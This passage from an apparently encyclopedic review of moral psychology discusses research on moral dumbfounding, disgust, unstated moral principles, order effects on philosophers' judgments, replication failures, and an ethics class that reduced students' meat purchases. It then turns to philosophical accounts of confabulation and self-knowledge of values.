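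Royzman and colleagues suspected that most people who condemn Julie and Mark do not believe the siblings escaped harm. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The students gave an average rating of 83 to the claim that the pair would keep their secret. But they gave only 25 to the claim that sex would not damage the relationship, and 20 to the claim that it would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them. Every student rated at least one of the story's assurances at 40 or lower.

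The researchers then interviewed 28 other students with an adapted version of the original procedure. Students who disapproved could pick reasons from a list and add their own. The interviewer went through the precautions in the story and told them that "no harm has occurred or will occur". None of the 21 who disapproved changed their verdict. Seventeen dropped at least one reason, and 15 chose a statement, at some point in the interview, that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong.

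By the usual signs, these students were dumbfounded. But when the researchers asked directly, all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all agreed they should not have given up their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. Ten students had also said that incest broke a moral rule, an objection that does not depend on harm, but seven of them still went on to say they had no strong reason.

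This is good evidence that the interview leads people to disown reasons they still hold. But someone who feels that incest is wrong may expect it to end badly because she feels that way, and Royzman and colleagues accept that this could be true of a substantial proportion of their students. They reply that the students sincerely believed in the harm, wherever the belief came from. If so, the students had a reason and, by Haidt's own definition, were not dumbfounded, though his claim that the moral judgment comes before the reasons could still be true of them.

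For a stricter count, the researchers surveyed 53 students several times during a semester. The students gave their verdict in the first survey and answered questions about harm and moral principles four weeks later. Only 14 believed both that the siblings had come to no harm and that breaking a moral norm for pleasure is acceptable if nobody gets hurt, which left them with neither kind of reason to object. Four of the 14 had condemned the act. In interviews, one of them withdrew her verdict, another gave up the principle, and a third explained that he had only meant that society disapproves. The fourth kept both his verdict and his principle without reconciling them. The researchers counted him as the only dumbfounded student, a rate of about 2 per cent.

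That rate is low partly because it includes the many students who had a reason to object and those who saw nothing wrong with the act. Only the 14 show what people do when they have truly run out of reasons, and they are too few for a reliable estimate. Ten of them had not condemned the siblings in the first place, which does favour the rationalists' view. Students might have adjusted their beliefs to fit their earlier verdicts, but those who most liked to be consistent were no more likely to condemn the act or to doubt the story's assurances. Physical disgust predicted condemnation on its own, but not after the researchers controlled for whether people thought the siblings' relationship would suffer.

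### Risk as a reason

Stanley and colleagues propose a reason for condemning Julie and Mark that holds even if someone accepts every assurance in the story. Julie and Mark did not know in advance that everything would turn out well, so people can condemn them for taking the risk. Similarly, a drunk driver who gets home safely has still done wrong, because he could have killed someone.

In three experiments, Stanley and colleagues had online participants read stories about taboo acts and rate how likely each act could have caused harm and how wrong it was. They made Julie and Mark first cousins to get a wider spread of judgments. People who thought harm was more likely also judged the acts more wrong, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.64.

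These correlations cannot show that risk matters more than disgust. In five of the six stories for which the researchers measured both, disgust correlated more strongly with wrongness than risk did. For Julie and Mark, the correlations were 0.80 for disgust and 0.61 for risk. Any of the three ratings could also have influenced the others.

So in a final experiment, with 636 people, the researchers reminded some participants of the risks. One group read three ways the act could have caused harm, such as failed contraception. The other group read three neutral ways the events could have differed, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, the first group rated Julie and Mark's act 5.04 on average, and the second rated it 4.57. For a story about cannibalism, the averages were 6.46 and 6.11. The differences are small, but participants were assigned to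 the groups at random, so the results suggest that thinking about risk can make verdicts harsher. The experiment did not measure how much risk contributed to the verdicts of people who had no such reminder, and they already thought cannibalism very wrong.

### How common is dumbfounding?

How often moral dumbfounding appears depends heavily on what researchers count. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding*, tried to measure it with methods others could repeat, first in interviews about four stories and then on computers. Rates were high when participants could select an unsupported declaration that the act was wrong, but fell when they had to select an outright admission that they had no reason.

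| Study | What counted as dumbfounding | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Haidt, Björklund and Murphy, interviews | Not accepting Julie and Mark's act after the counterarguments | 68% |
| Royzman and colleagues, interviews | Condemning the act and choosing "no strong reason" | 54% (15 of 28) |
| Royzman and colleagues, surveys | Condemning the act with no belief in harm and no principle against harmless violations, and not revising either view | 2% (1 of 53) |
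| McHugh and colleagues, interviews | Admitting to having no reasons | 17% |
| McHugh and colleagues, interviews | Making an unsupported declaration | 9% |
| McHugh and colleagues, computer task | Selecting an admission of having no reasons | 20% of students, 16% of an online sample |
| McHugh and colleagues, computer task | The same, or writing an unsupported declaration | 32% of students, 24% of an online sample |

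In a 2020 article, McHugh and colleagues challenged the strict count of Royzman and colleagues, because agreeing with a principle that a researcher has written doesn't show that the principle was behind a participant's verdict. McHugh's group therefore set aside only people who had also mentioned the reason in their own words. In further studies, they checked whether people applied the principle about harm consistently to other cases. Few did, and dumbfounding reappeared under these criteria.

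The objection is sound, but consistency is a demanding test of whether a reason produced a verdict, because someone may act on a reason once and never again. The two groups in effect measured different things. Royzman and colleagues tested whether people have any reason they could sincerely offer, and found that nearly all do. McHugh and colleagues looked for signs that the verdict rested on the reason, and often did not find them.

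### Making people feel disgust

If intuitions produce verdicts, researchers should be able to change a verdict by creating a feeling. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt tested this with people highly responsive to hypnosis. They hypnotized participants and told them to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, "take" for some and "often" for others. Participants then judged six mildly or moderately disgusting stories that each contained one of the words. Haidt reports that they condemned the acts more severely when a story contained their assigned word.

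Wheatley and Haidt's 2005 paper added a story about a student representative who chose discussion topics that would interest both professors and students. Some participants who read their hypnotic cue word in this story thought he had done something wrong, though they struggled to say what. As in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, the experimenters had planted a cause, here through hypnotic suggestion. But the suggestion worked on an unusual group, and it mostly made verdicts harsher without reversing them.

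Other researchers induced disgust with bad smells, bitter drinks and dirty rooms. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies, published and unpublished, in which the source of disgust was unrelated to the act people were judging. On average, disgust made verdicts harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, a very small effect. When they corrected for signs that positive results were more likely to be published, the estimate fell to −0.01. In 2020, eleven laboratories repeated a well-known experiment in which a bitter drink had apparently made people judge more severely, and they did not find the effect.

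There is therefore little reason to think that disgust from an unrelated source has much influence on moral verdicts. This weakens Haidt's case, because he had cited the hypnosis study as a direct test of his first link, but it does not refute his model. The intuitions in his model include sympathy and loyalty as well as disgust. A person disgusted by a drink may also see that her feeling has nothing to do with the act in the story. Disgust at incest itself could still produce a verdict about incest.

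### Haidt's exchanges with his critics

In a 2003 reply to Haidt, David Pizarro and Paul Bloom argued that earlier reasoning can shape people's quick intuitions, and that people deliberate when they face real moral dilemmas. Haidt answered that his model allows for both processes, and that the disagreement is mainly about how common they are.

Fine argues that conscious thought can also intervene between an intuition and a verdict. In one experiment she cites, participants pressed a key whenever a light came on while they listened to an elderly woman, Hilda, describe herself. Some expected to work with Hilda for a cash prize, so they had a motive to judge her accurately. These participants relied less on stereotypes about old people and responded more slowly to the light, which suggests that resisting their first impression took attention. In another study, people still angry from watching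 a film of a beating judged defendants in unrelated negligence cases more harshly. Angry participants who expected to explain their judgments to a researcher avoided this bias.

Most of this evidence concerns impressions of people, and it may not carry over to verdicts on acts that people find shocking. Haidt's model also allows for reasoning to override an intuition, as when Leo decides that Robert was entitled to speak. Fine accepts that research has not yet settled how often this happens, but she notes that over 90 per cent of people report some gap between how they would react to stereotyped groups and how they think they should. If these reports are accurate, people notice faults in their own intuitions more often than one would expect from Haidt's description of private reasoning.

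In 2004, Herbert Saltzstein and Tziporah Kasachkoff criticised the model. Haidt replied in *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum* that they had attacked a stripped-down version of it. He rejected their charges that it leaves out reasoning, reduces social influence to compliance and ignores development. He accepted that people could legitimately dispute the scope and nature of moral reasoning, and whether moral knowledge begins with innate ideas or with learning and reasoning.

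The 2001 article supports Haidt on the main charge. Four of the six links involve reasoning, and he states that three of those four have real effects on moral judgment. But critics had some grounds for their reading, because the article's summary introduces the hypothesis that "moral reasoning does not cause moral judgment". Pérez Zafrilla (2022), in *The Emotional Dog Was a Glauconian Canine*, adds that critics concentrated on the first half of the article, where Haidt contrasts his model with rationalism and describes individuals reacting to one another, and paid less attention to the second half, where he explains how groups shape intuitions and how reasoning and intuition fit together.

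### The strong claim and the modest claim

Haidt argues that people rarely reverse a moral judgment by reasoning in private, although other people's reasons can change their minds. Most objections count against a stronger claim than his, that reasons neither produce nor change moral judgments.

The strong claim is hard to maintain. People in Stanley and colleagues' last experiment judged an act more harshly after reading what could have gone wrong, and in other experiments arguments and principles have changed people's verdicts. Stanley and colleagues accept that people often weigh reasons in a biased way to protect a verdict they have already reached. They think this bias supports a weak form of anti-rationalism, but not the view that people typically have no reasons when they judge.

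The dumbfounding interviews do not fit the modest claim well, though they are often cited in support of it. An interviewer who argues with a student gives her another person's reasons, and Haidt says that kind of influence can work. Yet few students changed their verdict in 2000, and none did in the interviews that Royzman and colleagues ran. Haidt could answer that arguments persuade only when they trigger a new intuition, and that a reminder about contraception does not. To test that answer, researchers would have to predict which arguments will trigger one before they see which arguments persuade.

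The interviews also provide little evidence about private reasoning, because the students were answering challenges from the start. A better test would record people's first verdicts, leave them alone to think, and count how many reversed them. Haidt proposed distracting people instead. If reasoning only justifies verdicts, distraction should make the justifications worse but leave the verdicts unchanged. He also suggested that a verdict that stays the same despite large changes in the facts is a sign of post hoc reasoning. By that standard, people who object to Julie and Mark because of the harm should object less if they come to believe there was none. The interviewers in 2000 told students there was no harm, but did not check whether the students believed it.

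If the modest claim is right, Leo may learn little from Nadia's reasons about what made her condemn Robert. Her reasons can still change Leo's mind about Robert, and his answer can then change her mind.

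## Experiments on whether moral principles shape judgment and conduct

Leo changed his mind about Robert by applying the principle that people may break a confidence to prevent serious harm. If that principle governs his judgment, Leo should be able to state it when asked why he excused Robert. He should apply it just as readily when a colleague he dislikes breaks a confidence for the same reason. He should also respond to arguments about it, for instance by withdrawing his verdict if Nadia shows him that her illness never made driving dangerous.

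Psychologists have tested moral principles in all three ways. Passing one test is weak evidence that a principle guides people's judgment or conduct. Participants in the Swedish morality survey argued for the opposite of principles they had endorsed minutes earlier, so being able to defend a principle does not show that it guides what they think or do. Failing a test does not rule out a principle's influence, because people can follow rules they cannot state, as most native speakers do with grammar.

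### Principles that people follow but cannot state

The dumbfounding interviews asked students to defend a verdict on a single act. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, point out that a student who condemns Julie and Mark may be following no principle more complicated than "incest between siblings is wrong", which she can state perfectly well. To find out whether people can state their principles, researchers first have to establish which principles their verdicts follow. Cushman and colleagues tested three:

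- *Action:* causing harm by acting is worse than causing equal harm by failing to act.
- *Intention:* harm that someone intends as a means to a goal is worse than equal harm that she foresees as a side effect. Philosophers call this the doctrine of double effect.
- *Contact:* causing harm by touching the victim is worse than causing equal harm without touching him.

They wrote pairs of stories that differed in only one of these respects. In one story, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and Evan can pull a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into its path. The man's body will slow the boxcar and save the five. Three other stories each change one feature:

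- Jeff lets the man fall by not pulling a lever that would have kept him on the bridge, so comparing him with Evan tests the action principle.
- Frank pushes the man with his hands, which tests the contact principle.
- Dennis diverts the boxcar onto a side track, and his lever also happens to drop a man in front of it there. He does not need the man's death to save the five, so this comparison tests the intention principle.

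On a website, 332 people rated what the person in each story did, from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In 17 of the 18 pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the direction the principle predicts. In the remaining pair, they differed in the same direction, but not significantly. Some of the differences were small, with averages half a point apart or less in five of the six intention pairs.

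Participants whose ratings had followed a principle then saw the two stories side by side and explained why they had rated them differently. Coders classified 526 explanations, counting one as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings. The table gives the percentage of explanations of each kind, and some explanations fell into more than one row.

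| Explanation | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a difference that fits the ratings | 81 | 32 | 60 |
| Named a difference that does not fit them | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify them | 5 | 22 | 4 |
| Denied any moral difference between the stories | 2 | 17 | 13 |
| Claimed a mistake, or assumed facts not in the story | 10 | 29 | 32 |

Most people could state the action principle, but fewer than a third of the explanations for intention pairs were sufficient. Some participants said they had pressed the wrong button. Others assumed, contrary to the story, that nobody would be harmed. Cushman and colleagues think people confabulated some of these explanations because they could not justify their ratings.

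Some of these participants may have pressed the wrong button. Someone who rated two stories differently by accident has no principle to report, and such accidents would make up a larger share of the ratings in pairs where the real difference is small. Cushman and colleagues adjusted for the size of the difference in each pair, and participants' explanations still differed across the three principles. Participants also claimed mistakes or assumed extra facts after 9 per cent of judgments of intention and contact pairs, but after only 5 per cent of judgments of action pairs. If these were all honest reports of random slips, the rates should have been about the same.

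People could usually name physical contact as the difference between the two stories, but some then rejected it as a reason. One participant wrote "I guess I was fooled", explaining that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man. Cushman and colleagues doubt that anyone would reason from a principle and then disown it minutes later. They suggest that participants judged intuitively and worked out the principle when they compared the stories. People may have worked out the action principle in the same way, so the 81 per cent does not prove that they reasoned from it. Cushman and colleagues accept that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

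Other researchers have found the same pattern of verdicts. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues collected a larger set of online responses to dilemmas about double effect for *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007). Most participants could not give a justification that accounted for their verdicts. Ziano, Wang and colleagues tested 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online, and both groups judged harm more leniently when it was a by-product of an action, replicating an earlier finding.

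These verdicts may not come from a moral principle at all. Cushman and Young (2011) showed that the distinctions between acting and failing to act, and between means and side effects, also affect people's nonmoral perceptions of events. They present evidence that these perceptions produce the pattern in moral judgments. Someone might believe simply that killing on purpose is wrong, and think it clearer that Evan killed on purpose than that Dennis did. She could then state her moral principle correctly but be unable to say why it led her to judge the two men differently.

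### Changing who is sacrificed

People who can state a moral principle may still apply it only when they like the result. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) tested this with consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its consequences are. Its opponents hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they bring about more good.

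In one study, 88 California students read about someone who throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people on a bus. For half the students, the man was named Tyrone Payton and the 100 people were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the other half, he was named Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students rated whether the sacrifice was justified and how much they agreed with general statements, such as the claim that it is sometimes necessary to let a few innocent people die for a greater good. More liberal students gave more consequentialist answers when the victim had a stereotypically White name, while more conservative students' answers did not differ reliably between the two versions.

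The researchers found the same pattern among 176 people who read about throwing a dying man off an overcrowded lifeboat, in versions that differed only in the man's name. They asked some of them whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, and 92 per cent said no. In a separate survey of 238 students, 87 per cent said that a victim's race should not affect such decisions.

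Uhlmann and colleagues gave 38 students both versions of the trolley story, one after the other, to check whether liberals believed, on reflection, that past injustice gives a Black man's life a special claim to protection. Liberals who read about Chip first again favoured consequentialism more than those who read about the other victim first, but they then answered nearly the same way about the second victim as they had about the first. Across all the students, the correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.98, and everyone said that race should not count.

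The victim's name apparently influenced which principle the liberal students endorsed, but they then applied that principle to the next case even though doing so went against their original leaning. So a principle that someone adopts for a bad reason can still affect what they say next. But the two stories were almost identical, and students may have repeated their answers to avoid looking prejudiced.

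Conservatives applied the principle inconsistently in a different case. In a study early in the Iraq war, 144 students read about a military attack that killed civilians, whose deaths the attackers had foreseen but not intended. More conservative students approved of the attack more when Americans had killed Iraqis than when Iraqis had killed Americans. The reported analysis implies a gap of about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. Liberals showed no reliable difference. In a final study, 92 students unscrambled sentences containing either patriotic words or words about multiculturalism, then read about one of the attacks. When the victims were Iraqi, students who had seen patriotic words scored 4.17 on the consequentialism scale, compared with 3.59 for those who had seen multicultural words, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. When the victims were American, the words made no reliable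 difference.

These results are weaker evidence than one would expect from five studies. In four of them, the main finding had a p value between 0.03 and 0.05, where p is the probability of seeing a result at least this large if there were no real effect. Findings from small samples with p values just under 0.05 often fail to replicate. The test in the study of 38 students also appears to treat each student's two nearly identical answers as independent evidence, which would make its result look more certain than it is.

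Uhlmann and colleagues also combined answers about the particular killing and answers about general principles into a single score. The answers were closely related, but the combined score doesn't show how much of the shift was in the principle and how much was in the verdict on Tyrone or Chip. Participants were applying their stated principle unevenly if the shift was mostly in the verdict, but were changing the principle to fit if their general statements shifted too.

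In *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (2008), Bartels found that people's verdicts on dilemmas varied with how strongly they agreed with moral rules against harm, and with whether the dilemma drew attention to rules or to consequences. A person may sincerely believe both that killing is wrong and that saving more lives is better, and how the case is described may affect which principle she applies.

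### The order in which philosophers read the cases

Professional philosophers should do better on these tests, because they know the standard principles by name and many have argued about them for years. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with academics in other fields and with people outside universities. Participants judged hypothetical cases in different orders. The cases concerned double effect, the difference between acting and failing to act, and moral luck (whether a careless person deserves more blame when her carelessness happens to cause harm).

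The order of the cases affected the verdicts of all three groups by similar amounts, and it substantially affected whether philosophers later endorsed the general principles behind the cases. Suppose a philosopher first condemns pushing a man off a footbridge, then reads about diverting a trolley and condemns that too, to be consistent. If someone then asks her whether the difference between harming someone as a means and as a side effect matters morally, she may say no, because she has just judged two such cases alike. A colleague who read the cases in the other order may have approved of diverting the trolley and condemned the push, and now needs the distinction to explain why the two verdicts differ.

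The order of the cases could reasonably affect the philosophers' verdicts, because the first case may draw attention to something relevant to the second. An effect on their choice of principles is harder to defend, because they had all read the same cases by then. Their answers still depended on which case had come first, so at least some of them seem to have chosen a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

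*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), a later study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, tested whether reflection reduces the effects of order and wording on moral judgment. It used the trolley problem and a story about a disease in which the same outcomes can be described as lives saved or lives lost. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider different versions of a case or different ways of describing it. The delay did not reduce either effect on philosophers, who were no less affected than other academics. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues did no better. Later studies have confirmed these findings, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous.

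The experiments compared groups, so they show that the order of the cases swayed some philosophers, but they don't rule out that others have settled principles. They also used puzzles that philosophers famously disagree about. A philosopher who changes her view of double effect after reading two trolley stories may still hold firmly that torture for fun is wrong.

### Arguments and time to think

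If people's principles govern their moral judgments, a good argument should sway them more than a bad one, at least when they have time to think. In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tested this with 142 people, who read about consensual sex between an adult brother and sister and then read either a strong or a weak argument that it was acceptable. The strong argument was that people evolved to find incest disgusting because inbreeding harms children, so their disgust is no reason to condemn a couple who use contraception. The weak argument was that the siblings' lovemaking increased the amount of love in the world. Some participants gave their judgment immediately, while others had to think for two minutes first.

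The quality of the argument made no difference to people who answered immediately. Among those who had to wait, people who read the strong argument found the act more acceptable than those who read the weak one. This was good evidence against the view that reasons don't affect moral verdicts, because an argument seemed to change even a verdict that people in the dumbfounding interviews had maintained under determined questioning.

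The result did not hold up in larger samples. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two replications with Czech students, both preregistered, meaning that the researchers had published their plans beforehand. Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think affected verdicts. Among 717 students, the strength of the argument had a very small effect on verdicts, and two minutes of thought did not change that effect. At most, then, people are slightly sensitive to the quality of an argument. Time to think may still matter in other settings or for other kinds of people.

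In another experiment in the same 2012 paper, Paxton and colleagues had some participants solve puzzles with a tempting wrong answer before judging moral dilemmas. These participants were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, a verdict psychologists call utilitarian. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the work. In one, people who saw the puzzles first were no more likely than others to give utilitarian verdicts.

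Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, note that experiments which try to increase or reduce reflection have often failed to replicate, possibly because they do not change how much people reflect. The correlation between doing well on puzzles of this kind and accepting the sacrifice has held up better. People who do well tend to call the sacrifice permissible, but they are no more likely than others to call it the right thing to do. A utilitarian should recommend the act they think does the most good, so these people are probably not reasoning from utilitarianism. In studies of 455 and 428 people, Gouiran and Cova found that reflective people were also more lenient about minor wrongs, and that this leniency helped to explain the correlation.

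Slowing people down had little effect on their moral verdicts or stated values in *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*. About 1,500 people judged scenarios and stated their moral values, either under time pressure or after a delay. On the questions with a ten-second limit, the hurried group took about 7 seconds on average and the delayed group about 17. The differences between the groups were very small and not statistically significant. A few extra seconds may not be enough for anyone to reconsider a moral question.

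Asking people for reasons may affect their moral judgments more than giving them time to think. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. Paxton and colleagues had expected reflection to have nearly the opposite effect, but the finding is some evidence that having to give a reason can change a moral judgment.

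One explanation for the weak effect of good arguments is that people judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026, *Cognition*) conclude that how good people think an everyday argument is depends more on their prior beliefs than on the argument's quality. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to other kinds of flawed argument. A person who is sure that incest is wrong may find the evolutionary argument about as unconvincing as the one about love.

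### What students ate after a class on meat

These experiments measured written judgments. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer used ordinary philosophy teaching to test whether an argument changes conduct, then looked at what students bought for lunch.

In one experiment, researchers assigned 1,332 students in four large university classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophical article on its topic, could watch a related video, and spent 50 minutes in small-group discussion with a teaching assistant. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of students in the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity group.

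The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, in both groups, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 included meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. The students were buying lunch as usual, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the fall. The researchers also gave out food vouchers, but too few students used them for the results to show an effect.

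The drop in students' meat purchases is much better evidence than any questionnaire that moral teaching can change conduct, but it does not prove that the argument caused the change. Students might have bought less meat because the video upset them, or because their classmates and teaching assistant seemed to disapprove of eating it. The group averages also do not show whether the students who stopped buying meat were the ones who had come to think that eating it was wrong.

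In a follow-up study, all the students who received the lesson read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half also watched a video with footage of factory farms. Students' opinions shifted against factory-farmed meat and they bought less meat, with no detectable difference between those who had seen the footage and those who had not. This makes it less likely that shocking images caused the original result. Meat purchases stayed constant among 226 comparison students who did not receive the lesson, so a general change in what students were buying is unlikely to explain the fall.

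These results are compatible with Haidt's model, which allows other people's reasons and attitudes to change someone's mind, since a discussion group provides both. They are harder to reconcile with the view that moral reasons only justify what people were going to do anyway, because students bought less meat after a class in which they read and discussed reasons not to eat it.

### How the three tests come apart

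The same principle can pass one test and fail another. People's moral judgments fairly consistently distinguish harm used as a means from harm caused as a side effect, but most people cannot state this distinction. Philosophers can state it, yet whether they endorse it depends partly on which case they read first. Anyone can state the rule against killing innocent people for a greater good, but in Uhlmann and colleagues' studies people relied on it more when they sympathised with the victim. The action principle is the strongest candidate for a principle that people know they hold, although Cushman and colleagues did not test whether people abandon it when it protects someone they dislike.

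Arguments had little effect when people read a short one about incest and gave a verdict within minutes. They seem to have had more effect when students read a whole article on meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. Many of these students had probably never settled their view on the subject, and they could act on a new one at their next meal. The two sets of experiments differ in topic, length and social pressure, so we cannot tell which of these explains the different results. A researcher could test whether discussion mattered by giving some students the article to read alone and comparing their receipts with those of students who also discussed it.

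## What confabulation takes from endorsement and what it leaves

A student who took the class on meat might now buy vegetarian lunches and say she does so because factory farming is cruel. She may be right, or she may have stopped buying meat because the others in her discussion group seemed to disapprove of it. If she can't tell which, it is fair to ask whether she knows that she holds the value she professes. A sceptic can argue that she doesn't:

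1. To endorse a value, a person has to act from it.
2. People often cannot tell what they act from.
3. Therefore, people often cannot tell which values they endorse.

Acting from a value means being moved by it, not just behaving in a way that happens to fit it. A value someone endorses should sometimes affect what she does, but it need not be what moved her on the occasion she is explaining. The first premise is attractive because we distrust someone who praises generosity and never gives anything away, but that distrust supports only this weaker claim.

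The second premise draws on the experiments. The philosopher Robin Scaife used them in 2014 to argue for a related conclusion, and *Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority?* (de Bruin and Strijbos 2019) sets out his argument. People sometimes give inaccurate accounts of their own decisions, and they cannot distinguish these from accurate ones by looking inward. So from their own point of view alone, they can never be certain that an account is accurate. Scaife distinguishes this doubt from the worry that one might be a brain in a vat, because experimenters have repeatedly caught people confabulating, while there is no evidence that anyone is a brain in a vat.

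Scaife's answer is a good one, but certainty is a high standard. Someone who is right about her reasons nine times in ten, but can't tell when she is wrong, is never certain, yet she has good grounds for believing herself. The sceptic's argument against endorsement works only if such errors are common. The people in Morris and colleagues' studies were mostly right about why they chose a home, but nobody has measured how often people are right about why they make moral choices.

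### Knowing oneself by interpretation

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts much of what the sceptic says. He thinks we learn about our own attitudes much as we learn about other people's, by "turning our mindreading capacities upon ourselves" (quoted in Strijbos and de Bruin, 2015, *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*). Mindreading is psychologists' term for working out what someone thinks or wants. We have more evidence about ourselves, including our feelings and the words that run through our heads, but we still have to interpret it.

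According to Carruthers, a shopper in the stockings study who said that one pair was better made missed the cause of her choice and also credited herself with a judgment she had not made. This challenges Bortolotti's claim that people can know their own attitudes without knowing what caused them. Bortolotti relies on people sincerely reporting and endorsing those attitudes, but de Bruin and Strijbos point out that the dispute is about whether such reports have authority.

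Carruthers rejects neither premise, but his view limits the conclusion's reach. Interpretation can succeed, since we often know what our friends value, so the sceptic is right only where the evidence is thin or misleading. In Morris and colleagues' studies, choosers described their own weights more accurately than observers who had watched every choice. Carruthers could explain this by the feelings and inner speech that only the choosers had. To refute him, researchers would have to find people who report their attitudes accurately when all such cues are missing or misleading. In the card trick, participants held a photograph that served as a misleading cue, and most of them followed it.

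### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran rejects the premise that endorsing a value requires acting from it. If someone asks the student whether she believes that factory farming is cruel, she thinks about factory farms rather than searching her mind for a belief. She settles what she believes by deciding whether they are cruel. In Moran's view, she has authority over what she believes because the question is hers to decide, not because she is an expert on her own psychology. She endorses the value if she concludes that it is right, whatever changed what she eats for lunch.

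Swapped choices are a hard case for this account. The participant in the Swedish survey who opposed mass surveillance went on to argue for it. If her reasons determine what she thinks, she now favours it. But the experimenters had used a slip of paper to set that conclusion before she gave any reasons. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett cite the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who objects that in such cases reasons blindly follow preferences instead of regulating them.

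Moran could reply that she was not deliberating. She thought she had already answered the question and was explaining her answer, and if someone had asked her to consider surveillance afresh, she might have opposed it. The reply is fair, but it narrows his account a good deal, because people who state their values are often in her position, defending a view they believe they already hold.

We might also expect a view to last if someone reached it by reasoning. In Strandberg and colleagues' study, more than half of the altered answers that students accepted had returned to their original side a week later. Moran can allow for this too, because he holds that an avowal lapses once the person begins to doubt it. But then other people can learn little from her avowal about what she will think next week.

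Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett suggest that politically active people may resist the manipulation because often giving reasons for their views has made those views firmer. In the 2012 survey, activists seemed to notice more of the reversals on current issues. Strandberg and colleagues later found that activism made no difference.

Strijbos and de Bruin raise another difficulty. In their example, a parent sincerely concludes that time with the children matters more than a promotion, but keeps working late. The parent repeats this reasoning whenever the subject comes up, and eventually the other parent stops listening. Suppose the first parent then asks a colleague to send them home at five. Moran regards such techniques as manipulating oneself from outside, because they bypass one's judgment about what matters. Strijbos and de Bruin think he is wrong to classify them this way, because someone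 who takes precautions against her own habits, for good reasons, is taking responsibility for her values.

### Accounts that people live by

John Doris starts from a version of the sceptical argument that does not depend on how often people are wrong. In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* (2018), a summary of his 2015 book, he notes that a candidate can gain several percentage points by appearing first on the ballot, though hardly any voter would give ballot order as a reason for their choice. Doris calls a cause of someone's behaviour a "defeater" if she would not accept it as a reason for that behaviour. When a defeater is at work, he says, she is not exercising morally responsible agency.

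If being listed first on the ballot gains a candidate three percentage points, at least three voters in a hundred must have voted differently because of it, and the other 97 may have been unaffected. Doris thinks this is little comfort, since nobody can tell which voters were affected. It is wrong to praise or blame someone unjustly, so people should first be confident that no defeater was present, and they seldom can be confident of that for a single act.

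He answers the sceptic by arguing that responsible agency requires a person's behaviour to express her values, but does not require accurate self-knowledge. He defines her values as desires that move her fairly reliably, that she lets guide her plans, and that she would be willing to use in defending those plans. She need not be aware of them. A man who thinks he is being honest when he is being cruel is still doing what he wants, and the person he hurts can fairly blame him.

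Doris agrees that a value has to move the person who holds it, but he thinks people can tell what moves them, at least when they can look at more than one act. A single vote is weak evidence of a person's values, but if she has voted, argued and planned in the same direction for years, her values are a better explanation than coincidence. Other people can also help her see what moves her, as when a friend points out that she always seems miserable after a day at her dream job.

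A consistent pattern is weaker evidence than Doris suggests, because some defeaters are consistent too. The director who hired Tim might have the same bias at every interview and cite merit each time. To tell merit from bias, we would need cases where the two favour different candidates. Doris does ask for evidence about the psychological states behind the behaviour, but people usually lack it. *The Nietzschean precedent for anti-reflective, dialogical agency*, a commentary on his book, describes a test that Nietzsche's writings suggest: whether a person would disapprove of her action if she learned which of her drives had produced it. The director presumably would disapprove, even if her record were consistent.

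Doris also thinks that the accounts people give of themselves can change what they do. A woman who describes herself as someone who keeps her promises may keep one partly because of that description, even if her record is poor. She works out these accounts with other people, who then expect her to live by them. Vargas (2018), in *Reflectivism, Skepticism, and Values*, describes this as a view on which agency depends on social and collaborative practices, not on accurate reflection.

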